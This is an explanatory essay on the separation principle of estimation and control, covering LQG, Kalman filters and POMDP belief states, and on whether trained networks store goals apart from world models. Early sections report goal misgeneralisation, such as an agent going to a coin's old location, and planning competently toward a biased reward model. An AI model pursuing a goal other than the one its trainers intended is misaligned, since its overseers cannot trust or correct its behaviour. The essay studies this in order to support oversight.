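# The separation principle of estimation and control, and whether trained networks keep goals apart from world models

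## Goals, world models and why one would want to tell them apart

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a ship or a chemical plant, by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. According to its separation principle, the best possible controller for a certain class of problems consists of two parts, one that estimates the system's state and one that uses the estimate to choose an action. Neural networks that learn to act face much the same task, but no one designs these two parts in advance. Whether a similar split forms during training matters to people who want to find a network's goal, and perhaps change it, without disturbing its model of the world.

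### A boat in fog

Suppose a boat has to stay at its mooring buoy in fog using only its thrusters. Wind and current push the boat away. The crew cannot see the buoy and rely on a sonar that gives a rough position every few seconds and sometimes gives nothing.

The *state* is the set of variables that, together with future actions and chance, determines what happens next. *Dynamic positioning, system identification and control of marine vessels* (Bargouth, Dalen and Di Ruscio, 2022) uses six for a vessel of this kind: two for position, one for heading, and three for the rates at which those change. A current that shifts over time would have to be included too. An *observation* is what the sensors measure, usually a partial and noisy function of the state. In the paper's model, it contains only the three numbers for position and heading, so the speeds must be obtained another way. The *dynamics*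 are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Thrust and wind accelerate the boat, drag from the water slows it, and a heavier boat responds less to these forces. The *cost* is a function that scores states and actions, and the designer uses it to specify the goal. For the boat, it could be the squared distance from the buoy plus some weight times the squared thrust, to account for fuel use.

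An *estimator* turns past observations and actions into an estimate of the state. Suppose the last estimate put a boat 4 metres east of the buoy, and the dynamics predict that the current has since carried it to 6 metres. The sonar now reads 8. An estimator that weights the prediction and the sonar equally puts the boat at 7 metres. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines predictions and measurements in this way, but sets the weights from the statistics of the noise. If the sonar stops returning readings, the estimator uses the prediction alone. A *control law* then takes the estimate, 7 metres in this example, and returns an action, such as a push to the west.

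Ships that hold position without anchors keep their goal separate from their estimate of the ship's motion. Kvaal, Østby and Breivik (2022) write in *DP and the Art of Perfect Positioning* that to keep a position, "you must know both where you are and where you want to be". The systems they describe have a guidance unit that computes the motion toward the desired position, a model-based estimator that computes the actual motion, and a controller that compares the two and determines the forces to apply. The goal is stored in an identifiable place, so an operator can enter a new position without changing the estimator.

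A *world model* is whatever in an agent carries information about the dynamics, the sensors and the current state, so the term covers more than the estimator.

### Networks that learn to act

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. It turns readings into an action by passing them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate values are called activations. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, which acts and receives a reward (the negative of cost). A learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

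Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's side of the loop with two equations. The agent picks its action from an internal state, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, where $\pi$ is its policy. It then updates the internal state from that action and the next observation, $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. In a recurrent network, the internal state is a list of activations that the network carries from one moment to the next, usually called the *hidden state*. The hidden state is in the computer and is different from the state of the world, which includes the boat's actual position and speed. The agent on the boat needs a hidden state because a single sonar reading does not reveal which way the boat is drifting.

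A recurrent network's hidden state often seems to do an estimator's job. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) found that as networks learned how much reward each action would bring, their hidden states became more and more correlated with the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the environment's state. This held for the variables that mattered for good control, but the correlation weakened over training for irrelevant ones, which suggests that the goal affects what the network keeps track of.

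*End-to-end training* adjusts all of a network's weights together on one objective and assigns no part a task in advance. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, used it to train a network of 92,000 parameters that turned camera images directly into motor torques for robot tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. Earlier methods had often needed hand-engineered components for perception, state estimation and low-level control. Without those components, the designer can no longer tell from the design which part of the network does which job. Murphy's general diagram of an agent shows the goal as a separate item, which the agent compares with its internal state to compute reward, but end-to-end training does not build one into the network.

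### Why look for the goal

A trained agent may pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal. It can happen when a feature of the environment is correlated with reward during training but not afterwards. If every harbour in the boat's training had a foghorn beside the mooring buoy, staying at the buoy and staying at the foghorn would earn the same reward. The trainers would learn which one the agent had been pursuing only when it reached a harbour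 with the foghorn somewhere else.

A better world model does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the dynamics and the reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the dynamics model can make the agent's behavior worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

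Misdirected agents can also show consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a small maze, some on one target and most on two targets in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice that training had not covered, and recorded which object it reached first. Across 276 pairings, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings not used to fit the scores. Agents trained on two targets still favoured features of the earlier one. This regularity needs explaining, but a score fitted to behaviour does not establish that the network contains a matching quantity.

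If a trained network stored its goal separately from its world model, an engineer could read the goal before deploying the agent and overwrite it if it was wrong, without changing what the agent knows about the world. Attempts so far have had partial success. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found 11 channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the location of a piece of cheese, and could steer the agent by modifying a single activation. But they also concluded that the network's goals were redundant and distributed. In a language model, Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, located 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encodes the next subtask of a coding job. Transplanting that output into a program in another language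 could make the model write the transplanted subtask there. But the model appeared to keep retrieving its goal from the prompt instead of storing it in one place. A goal in a prompt is also easier to find than one that training has put into the weights, because anyone can read the prompt.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

The simplest tool for this kind of search is the *linear probe*, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced in its classifier form. Researchers run the trained network and record its activations $h$ at many moments, along with the true value of some variable. Without changing the network, they then fit a linear formula $Wh + b$ that predicts the variable from the activations. If the formula predicts the boat's distance from the buoy on voyages not used in the fitting, the activations contain this information in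 a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that later layers may never use what the probe reads, and that the probe may be reading a correlate of the variable instead. They recommend a control task, which means fitting the same kind of probe to randomly labelled inputs and measuring how much better the real one does. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence, because the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum recovers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure in language models more accurately than comparable linear ones.

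In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the rest. On most tasks these agents did about as well as fully trained ones, and they could recall information over hundreds of steps using their untrained memory. Evidently a random recurrent network retains a lot of information about the past that later layers can extract. Finding the boat's position in a hidden state with a probe therefore does not show that training built an estimator there.

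To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. They can remove the direction that the probe found, by subtracting from $h$ its component along that direction, and watch whether behaviour changes. If it does not, the network may still have a second copy of the information. They can also add the direction to the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments of this sort on an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. Adding directions from trained probes to its activations made it take a long route where it would normally take the short one, with random directions as the comparison. This result is much better evidence that the agent uses the information than a probe's accuracy is.

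Goals are especially difficult to probe for because a probe needs a variable that changes. The boat's position changes from minute to minute, but if an agent has only ever had one goal, a probe could "predict" that goal perfectly with the constant $b$ alone.

### Three divisions that people run together

Separating goals from world models can mean at least three things, and an argument that establishes one may have no bearing on the others.

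Estimation and control are separate programs on the boat. The first estimates the boat's position from sonar readings and past thrust, and the second uses that estimate to set the thrust.

If the owner moves the mooring across the harbour, the goal (the boat's desired position) changes, but the dynamics (the boat's weight and its response to the thrusters) stay the same.

A solution can differ in structure from its implementation. The formula for the best thrust may use an estimate as an intermediate step, but the onboard computer could implement it as one enormous table from sequences of readings to thrusts, with no estimate anywhere in it.

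A control law depends on the dynamics as well as the cost, so the split between estimation and control is not the same as the split between world model and goal. Suppose $x$ is the boat's distance from the buoy, and one unit of thrust $u$ moves it by $b$ metres, so that the next distance is $x + bu$. Let the cost at each step be $x^2 + ru^2$, where $r$ is the weight on fuel use. Over an unlimited run, the best rule has the form $u = -kx$. The best $k$ is one half both for a light boat with $b = 1$ and $r = 2$ and for a heavy boat with $b = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $r = 3$. Somebody who found this value in the controller could not tell how much its designer cared about fuel without knowing how heavy the boat was. So even when the estimator is fully separate, a single number in the controller can combine the goal with part of the world model.

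Behavioural experiments can test for a division between goal and dynamics. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. They cite experiments in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old spot, and of a habit if it keeps going. However, the test measures behaviour, and Abel and Ho also stress that different representations of a goal can lead to the same behaviour.

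The gap between solution and implementation also appears in ship positioning. The drilling vessel *Eureka* had automatic position control in 1961. According to Kvaal and colleagues, the system consisted mainly of three standard industrial electronic controllers, one for each direction of movement. These controllers compute their output from the position error, its running total and its rate of change. Bargouth and colleagues date the first system based on modern, model-based control theory to work published in 1980. Someone who observed only that a ship held its position could not have told which kind of control system it used.

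Control theory offers a candidate template for networks because, for a class of problems described in the next section, an engineer can provably design the estimator and the control law separately without losing performance. Both parts have exact definitions, so researchers can search a network for something specific, such as activity that tracks the boat's position and would stay the same if the price of fuel changed. But engineers build the two parts into a ship, whereas in a network trained end to end, only reward could favour keeping them separate, and reward depends on what the agent does, regardless of the mechanism behind it.

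## The separation principle in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

The two-part design is provably best for a class of problems called linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, after their linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Lecture slides from Stanford, *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), state the problem for time steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, N$:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t.$$

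Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $y$ the observation, each a list of numbers. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without any action, $B$ what an action adds, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The disturbance $w$ represents effects such as gusts of wind, and $v$ is the error in the sonar. Both are Gaussian (following a bell curve) with mean zero. They are independent of each other and of the starting state, and their values at different steps are also independent. Their covariance matrices, $W$ and $V$, describe how large the noise is in each variable and how the noise in different variables is correlated.

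The cost is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right) + x_N^\top Q x_N.$$

The expression $x^\top Q x$ is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. If the buoy is at zero, $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from it and $R$ sets the penalty for thrust. The controller has access to every reading so far but not to $x$ itself. The task is to find the rule, linear or not, that maps readings to actions with the lowest expected cost.

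### The two parts and what goes into each

Suppose for a moment that the fog lifts and the crew can see the state. The best action is then $u_t = -K_t x_t$, and an engineer finds the control gain $K_t$ by working backwards from the last step. The lowest expected cost still to come from state $x$ is $x^\top P_t x$ plus a constant, where $P_N = Q$ and

$$P_t = Q + A^\top P_{t+1}A - A^\top P_{t+1}B\,(R + B^\top P_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^\top P_{t+1}A,$$

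$$K_t = (R + B^\top P_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^\top P_{t+1}A.$$

The equation for $P_t$ is a Riccati equation. Its first term is the cost of the present state, the second is the future cost if no control is applied at time $t$, and the third is the reduction in cost from applying the optimal control instead.

In fog, the crew needs the Kalman filter, which corrects the model's prediction $\hat x^-$ with each new reading:

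$$\hat x^-_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + Bu_t, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = \hat x^-_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,(y_{t+1} - C\hat x^-_{t+1}).$$

When the prediction put the boat at 6 metres, the sonar read 8 and the crew settled on 7, the filter gain $L$ was one half. The right value of $L$ depends on $S_t$, the covariance of the prediction's error, which obeys a Riccati equation of its own:

$$L_t = S_tC^\top(CS_tC^\top + V)^{-1},$$

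$$S_{t+1} = AS_tA^\top + W - AS_tC^\top(CS_tC^\top + V)^{-1}CS_tA^\top.$$

A noisier sonar lowers $L$, and stronger gusts raise it. The two Riccati equations have the same form. Replacing $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ in the control equation with $A^\top$, $C^\top$, $W$ and $V$ gives the filter equation, except that the filter equation runs forward from the initial uncertainty.

The separation principle is the theorem that $u_t = -K_t\hat x_t$ is the optimal rule for the original problem, with exactly the same two gains as above. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) describe the estimator as optimal for someone who cannot choose the actions, and the control law as optimal for someone who knows the state perfectly. The matrices divide between the gains as follows.

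| Matrix | What it describes | Affects control gain $K$ | Affects filter gain $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | how the state develops by itself | yes | yes |
| $B$ | what actions do | yes | no |
| $Q$ | cost of the state | yes | no |
| $R$ | cost of actions | yes | no |
| $C$ | what the sensors measure | no | yes |
| $W$ | size of disturbances | no | yes |
| $V$ | size of sensor errors | no | yes |

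$L$ does not depend on $B$, but the estimator still uses $B$ for its prediction. Only $Q$ and $R$, which specify the designer's goal, are absent from the estimator.

### Why the split costs nothing

The best estimate of the state need not be the best basis for action, so the theorem needs a proof. The proof starts with the estimation error, $e_t = x_t - \hat x_t$. If the crew orders a thrust that moves the boat 3 metres west, the boat moves 3 metres and so does the prediction, because the crew knows what it ordered. The thrust cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

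$$e_{t+1} = (I - L_{t+1}C)(Ae_t + w_t) - L_{t+1}v_{t+1}.$$

There is no $u$ in this equation. The crew could steer sensibly or at random and its estimation errors would be the same.

The lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Problems* prove, without assuming a Kalman filter, that control does not affect the errors of the best state estimates. The proof compares two copies of the system, one controlled and one uncontrolled, with exactly the same noise. Control shifts the state and the measurements by amounts that the controller can calculate and subtract. After the subtraction, the controlled copy's measurements carry the same information as the uncontrolled copy's, so the best estimates have the same errors.

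The second half of the proof concerns the cost. With the help of the Riccati equation for $P$, the expected cost of any policy becomes

$$J = J_{\text{known}} + E\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}(u_t + K_tx_t)^\top M_t\,(u_t + K_tx_t), \qquad M_t = R + B^\top P_{t+1}B.$$

$J_{\text{known}}$ is what the best controller would pay if it could see the state, and no policy can change it. The sum measures how far the actions depart from that controller's choice, $-K_tx_t$. A crew in fog can't make this departure zero because it doesn't know $x_t$. But it can write $x_t = \hat x_t + e_t$. Given the readings, the error $e_t$ averages zero, while $u_t$ and $\hat x_t$ are both fixed, so the cross terms vanish and each term of the sum splits in two:

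$$E\left[(u_t + K_t\hat x_t)^\top M_t\,(u_t + K_t\hat x_t)\right] + E\left[e_t^\top K_t^\top M_tK_t\,e_t\right].$$

The right-hand term is the loss from not knowing the state, and the crew's actions cannot affect it. The left-hand term is never negative, and $u_t = -K_t\hat x_t$ makes it zero, so no other rule can do better.

The goal affects how heavily an estimation error is penalised, since $K$ and $M$ depend on $Q$ and $R$. The best estimate is still the same for every goal, because the conditional mean (the average of the state given all the readings) minimises all of these weighted squared errors at once. The estimator therefore doesn't need to favour the variables that the goal weights most heavily.

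### Conditions

The argument requires linear dynamics and sensors, a quadratic cost, and zero-mean noise that does not depend on the actions. It also assumes that the action has no upper limit and that the controller has access to all the matrices and to its past readings and actions.

Separation does not require Gaussian noise. *Linear Quadratic Problems* introduces the Gaussian assumption only at the end, and Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, also note that separation holds in discrete time for other kinds of noise. With such noise, the estimator is still the conditional mean, but this may be a complicated nonlinear function of the readings. Gaussian noise makes it linear, and the Kalman filter can compute it with gains an engineer calculated before the boat left harbour.

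The other conditions are more restrictive. A thruster with a maximum force violates one of them. If the sonar worked better close to the buoy, the boat's movements would affect the estimation errors and the proof would fail at its first step. The form of the cost also matters. In *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems*, Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983) used the exponential of a quadratic cost, which penalizes bad outcomes more heavily. They found that the filter then depends on the cost.

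### A gap in the early proofs

Much of the early theory used continuous time, where it is harder to show that the estimation errors do not depend on the control law. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, trace the difficulty to the fact that actions depend on readings, which in turn depend on earlier actions. If the control law is linear, every signal stays Gaussian and the Kalman filter computes the conditional mean. But the theorem should also cover nonlinear laws, which make the readings non-Gaussian. The conditional mean might then differ from the Kalman estimate, and a nonlinear controller might extract more information from the readings than a linear one. A common mistake was to assume without proof that the error covariance does not depend on the control law.

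The problem does not arise in the usual discrete-time setting, because each action depends only on readings that have already arrived, and one can subtract the action's effects step by step. Several textbooks therefore derived the continuous-time covariance by letting the steps shrink to zero. Georgiou and Lindquist reject this as circular because it assumes that the continuous-time covariance obeys the limiting equation.

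Earlier repairs restricted the control laws. Murray Wonham's 1968 proof covered laws in which a small change in the estimate produces at most a proportional change in the action. It also required as many independent measurements as state variables, which would exclude a vessel with measurements of only three of its six state variables. Lindquist's *On Feedback Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (1973) defined a wider class of linear and nonlinear laws and found the best one by solving a related problem without a feedback loop.

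Georgiou and Lindquist instead require the loop to be *deterministically well-posed*. The loop's equations must have exactly one solution for every possible noise path, not just almost every path, and that solution must not depend on future noise. They prove that in such a loop the readings carry the same information whether the controller is on or off. The error covariance therefore cannot depend on the control law, and the rest of the proof holds. The rule $-K\hat x$ is the best of all well-posed laws, including nonlinear ones.

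This requirement excludes, for example, a control law that pushes with size $|x|^{2/3}$. Under that law, with no noise, a boat that starts at zero could stay there for any length of time and then move off, and the equations do not determine when. Few engineers would need such a law. A bigger drawback is that well-posedness is often difficult to verify. Georgiou and Lindquist extend their theorem to noise with sudden jumps, provided the resulting loop is well-posed. In their example, a disturbance jumps up or down by one unit at a random moment. They derive the filter and the control law but cannot prove that the loop is well-posed.

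### Stability, certainty equivalence and separation

People use the name "separation principle" for results of different strength, and the weakest is about stability alone. Take any constant $K$ that would bring the boat back to the buoy if the crew could see, and any constant $L$ that makes the estimation error die out. Without noise, the two together give

$$x_{t+1} = (A - BK)x_t + BKe_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = (I - LC)Ae_t.$$

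The error shrinks regardless of what the boat does, and once it is gone the boat moves as if there were no fog. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the continuous-time version and warns that this result does not prove optimality. For example, with $A = B = 1$, a gain of $K = 1.5$ makes the boat overshoot the buoy by half its distance at every step, so it eventually reaches the buoy but wastes fuel.

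This weaker result is the one that Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, extend to nonlinear systems. They call a system contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The plant (the system under control) is contracting when the controller sees the true state.
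- The estimator is contracting, whatever actions and readings it receives.
- The estimator's equations reproduce the plant's when its estimate is correct.
- The action changes at most in proportion to the estimate, and the plant's rate of change at most in proportion to the action.

The combined system then converges exponentially to its resting point from any starting state, even if the plant would be unstable without control. If the engineer designs the estimator and the controller using a slightly wrong model, the bound on the remaining error grows with the size of the mistake in the model.

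Gokhale and colleagues apply the theorem to recurrent neural networks, but the network models the plant, and engineers design a controller and an estimator for it. The theorem guarantees stability but not optimality, and it gives no reason to expect that a network trained as a controller will contain an estimator.

*Certainty equivalence* is a much stronger property than separation: the best action is the one that would be best if the point estimate were the true state. LQG problems have it, since $K$ does not depend on how noisy the measurements are. The idea came from economics. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to Herbert Simon in 1956 and a similar result to Henri Theil in 1954. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) considers a planner who must act over several periods. Under certain conditions, the best first action is the same as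 if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe the property as a two-step process of optimising as if the future were known and then replacing the unknown values with forecasts. In control engineering, Joseph and Tou extended the theory of linear systems to noisy observations in 1961.

Replacing an uncertain quantity by its mean is ambiguous, as van de Water and Willems (1981) point out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. Suppose an uncertain factor $a$ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its mean is 5. The same factor can be written as $c^2$, with $c$ equally likely to be 1 or 3. The mean of $c$ is 2, which gives a factor of 4, so two descriptions of the same system lead to different controllers. Van de Water and Willems therefore average actions instead. They find the best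 action for each possible course of the noise, as if the controller knew that course, and then take the mean of these actions given the readings. They prove that the LQG problem is certainty equivalent in this sense.

Separation proper lies between the two. Derpich and Yüksel say that it holds when some optimal policy uses the readings only through the conditional mean of the state. The control law need not be the one for a known state. If there were a reef just east of the buoy, the cost would rise steeply on that side and no longer be quadratic. The Kalman filter would still be the right estimator, and its designer wouldn't have to know about the reef. But the best control law would keep the boat further west if the sonar was poor, so its designer would have to know how accurate the estimates will be. This problem therefore has separation without certainty equivalence. Wonham's theorem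 already allowed for costs more general than quadratic ones, and belief states generalize the idea further.

### The gains in one dimension

Let the state be a single number, the boat's distance from the buoy, and let $B = C = 1$. Over a long run both gains settle to constants:

$$P = Q + \frac{A^2PR}{R + P}, \quad K = \frac{AP}{R + P}, \qquad S = W + \frac{A^2SV}{S + V}, \quad L = \frac{S}{S + V}.$$

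If all the other quantities are also 1, the control equation reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$. Its positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618, so $K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618$. The filter equation is identical, so $L$ is also 0.618. A crew that believes it is 10 metres from the buoy orders enough thrust to move 6.18 metres. When it gets a sonar reading, it moves its estimate 61.8% of the way from the prediction to the reading. The rows below change one quantity at a time.

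| Change | Control gain $K$ | Filter gain $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| $Q = 4$ (distance costs four times as much) | 0.828 | 0.618 |
| $V = 4$ (sonar errors have four times the variance) | 0.618 | 0.390 |
| $B = 2$ (thrust is twice as effective) | 0.414 | 0.618 |
| $A = 1.2$ (distance grows by 20% a step if nobody acts) | 0.794 | 0.661 |

The cost splits into two parts, as in the proof. In the first row the average cost per step is 2.236, of which 1.618 would remain with perfect sight and 0.618 is due to the fog. The poorer sonar raises the total to 3.180, but the crew should still respond to any given estimate in the same way. When $A$ rises to 1.2, both gains have to change. Any uncorrected distance will grow, so the crew should push the boat harder, and any error in the estimate will grow too, so they should give the sonar more weight.

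### The control gain combines the goal with the dynamics

Other pairs of boats can share a gain, as the light and heavy boats shared a gain of one half. The gain $K = 0.794$ in the last row of the table, where $A = 1.2$ and $Q = 1$, could also come from a boat with $A = 1$ whose owner cares about three times as much about distance ($Q = 3.05$). The theorem therefore separates estimation from control without separating the goal from the world model.

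An owner who changes the goal can keep the estimator and needs only a new $K$. But if the owner makes the boat heavier and keeps the goal, $K$ has to change along with the estimator, because the control law also contains information about the boat.

In one dimension, $A$ and $B$ can be read from the estimator, which uses both for its predictions. With $A$ and $B$ known, $K$ determines the ratio of $Q$ to $R$ but not their individual values, because multiplying $Q$ and $R$ by the same positive number changes no action, as *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes.

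With more state variables, the gain no longer determines even the ratio. For a vessel with six state variables and three directions of thrust, $Q$ and $R$ contain 27 independent numbers and $K$ has only 18, so many different costs must produce the same gain. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) proves that the true $Q$ can be impossible to identify even from optimal behaviour. It aims only to find a $Q$ that reproduces the right gain, and argues that nobody can do better in such cases.

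Two costs with different $Q$ matrices can lead to the same gain. Suppose a boat has position $p$ and speed $v$, so that without noise its next position is $p + v$, and thrust $u$ changes its speed. One owner's cost at each step is $p^2 + v^2 + u^2$, and another's is $(p + v)^2 + v^2 + u^2$. Since $p + v$ is the next position, the second owner counts the same position costs one step early. Over an unlimited run, both owners therefore want the same gain. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) characterises the whole family of costs that fit the same behaviour once $A$ and $B$ are known. The family includes costs that differ by an amount no action can affect. Here, that amount is the cost of the first position, which only the first owner counts.

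The two costs agree only because of how this boat moves. If the boat covered $v/2$ in each step, $p + v$ would no longer be its next position, and the second owner's cost would in effect penalize speed more than the first's. The best gains for the two owners would then differ. So a cost recovered from the old boat's controller could fit everything that boat did and still give the wrong gains for the new one.

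## Belief states: a weaker separation that holds more widely

With a reef beside the buoy, the Kalman filter was still the right estimator, but the control law had to allow for the accuracy of the estimates. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the filter can fail too, because an average and a covariance may not describe what the agent knows. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging the two positions would put it between the fifth and sixth floors, where it almost certainly is not.

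A *belief state* is the probability distribution over states given everything the agent has observed and done. If the estimator computes this whole distribution, the best controller still splits into an estimator and a control law, under much weaker conditions than those of LQG.

### The model and the belief update

The standard setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a set of observations $o$ and three functions:

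- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These are the dynamics.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. This describes the sensors.
- $r(s, a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The agent has to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing has to be linear, quadratic or Gaussian.

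Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent currently assigns to state $s$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum is a prediction from the dynamics, and multiplying by $O$ corrects it with the new observation, much as the Kalman filter does. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

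Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. If the robot runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. At first it is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although all the squares it has seen look the same.

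The reward $r$ does not appear in the belief update, so two agents with opposite goals will have the same belief if they start with the same one, use the same $T$ and $O$, take the same actions and receive the same observations. The belief depends on the agent's actions but not on the rule that chose them. Malikopoulos (2024) states this as a theorem for linear systems in *Combining learning and control in linear systems*.

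This assumes that the agent doesn't see its rewards as it acts. *Sondik, et al., 1973* (2016), a summary of an early POMDP paper, lists this assumption. An agent that did see its rewards could use them as evidence about the state. The reward function would then be part of the sensor model, and the belief update would depend on it.

### Why the belief is enough

According to Monahan (1982, *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*), Shiryaev and Dynkin first studied control with incomplete information about the state. Striebel proved that, for a wide class of problems, the belief contains all the information needed to choose an action. At about the same time, Aoki and Åström (1965, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*) formulated versions of the problem with a fixed number of steps.

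The argument works backwards from the last step. With one action left, the expected reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, so the best action depends on the past only through $b$. With two actions left, the agent also has to consider what it might observe in between. The probability of each observation is the denominator of the belief update, which depends only on $b$ and $a$. The belief that would follow, $b^{a,o}$, depends only on $b$, $a$ and $o$. The same holds for any number of remaining steps $t$, so the highest expected reward still to come is

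$$V_t(b) = \max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\,V_{t-1}(b^{a,o})\right].$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $b$. The same action is therefore optimal after any two histories that lead to the same belief, and an agent cannot do better by remembering more than its belief.

The recursion turns the POMDP into a problem with a fully visible state, the belief. The agent's reward now depends on what it believes. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is harmless because the estimator uses a correct model, so its beliefs are the true probabilities. With a wrong model, the agent could mistakenly believe that it is in a good state and expect rewards that never arrive.

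Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that $V_t$ is piecewise linear and convex. The value of any fixed plan is linear in $b$ because it is an average over states weighted by the belief. $V_t$ is the value of the best plan at each belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. Because $V_t$ is convex, a free observation never lowers the reward an optimal agent can expect.

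Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, notes that the result requires a single controller with access to all past readings and actions. Two crews steering one boat with separate sonars and no radio between them would not meet this condition. Sensor errors must also not depend on the distant past except through the state. Engineers can often satisfy this condition by adding a variable to the state, such as a slowly drifting bias in the sonar.

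### The tiger problem

In a well-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the game places the tiger behind a random door again.

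Let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, initially 0.5. If the agent hears it on the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.85.$$

After a second sound from the left, $p$ is $0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225)$, or 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, $p$ returns to 0.5. The penalty for opening the tiger's door does not affect these numbers.

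The payoffs matter when the agent decides whether to open a door. If the penalty is $L$, opening the right-hand door earns $10p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is zero at $p = L/(10+L)$. The break-even belief is 0.909 for a penalty of 100 and 0.667 for a penalty of 20.

| Sounds from the left, minus sounds from the right | Belief $p$ | Average payoff of opening the right-hand door, penalty 100 | The same, penalty 20 |
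|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

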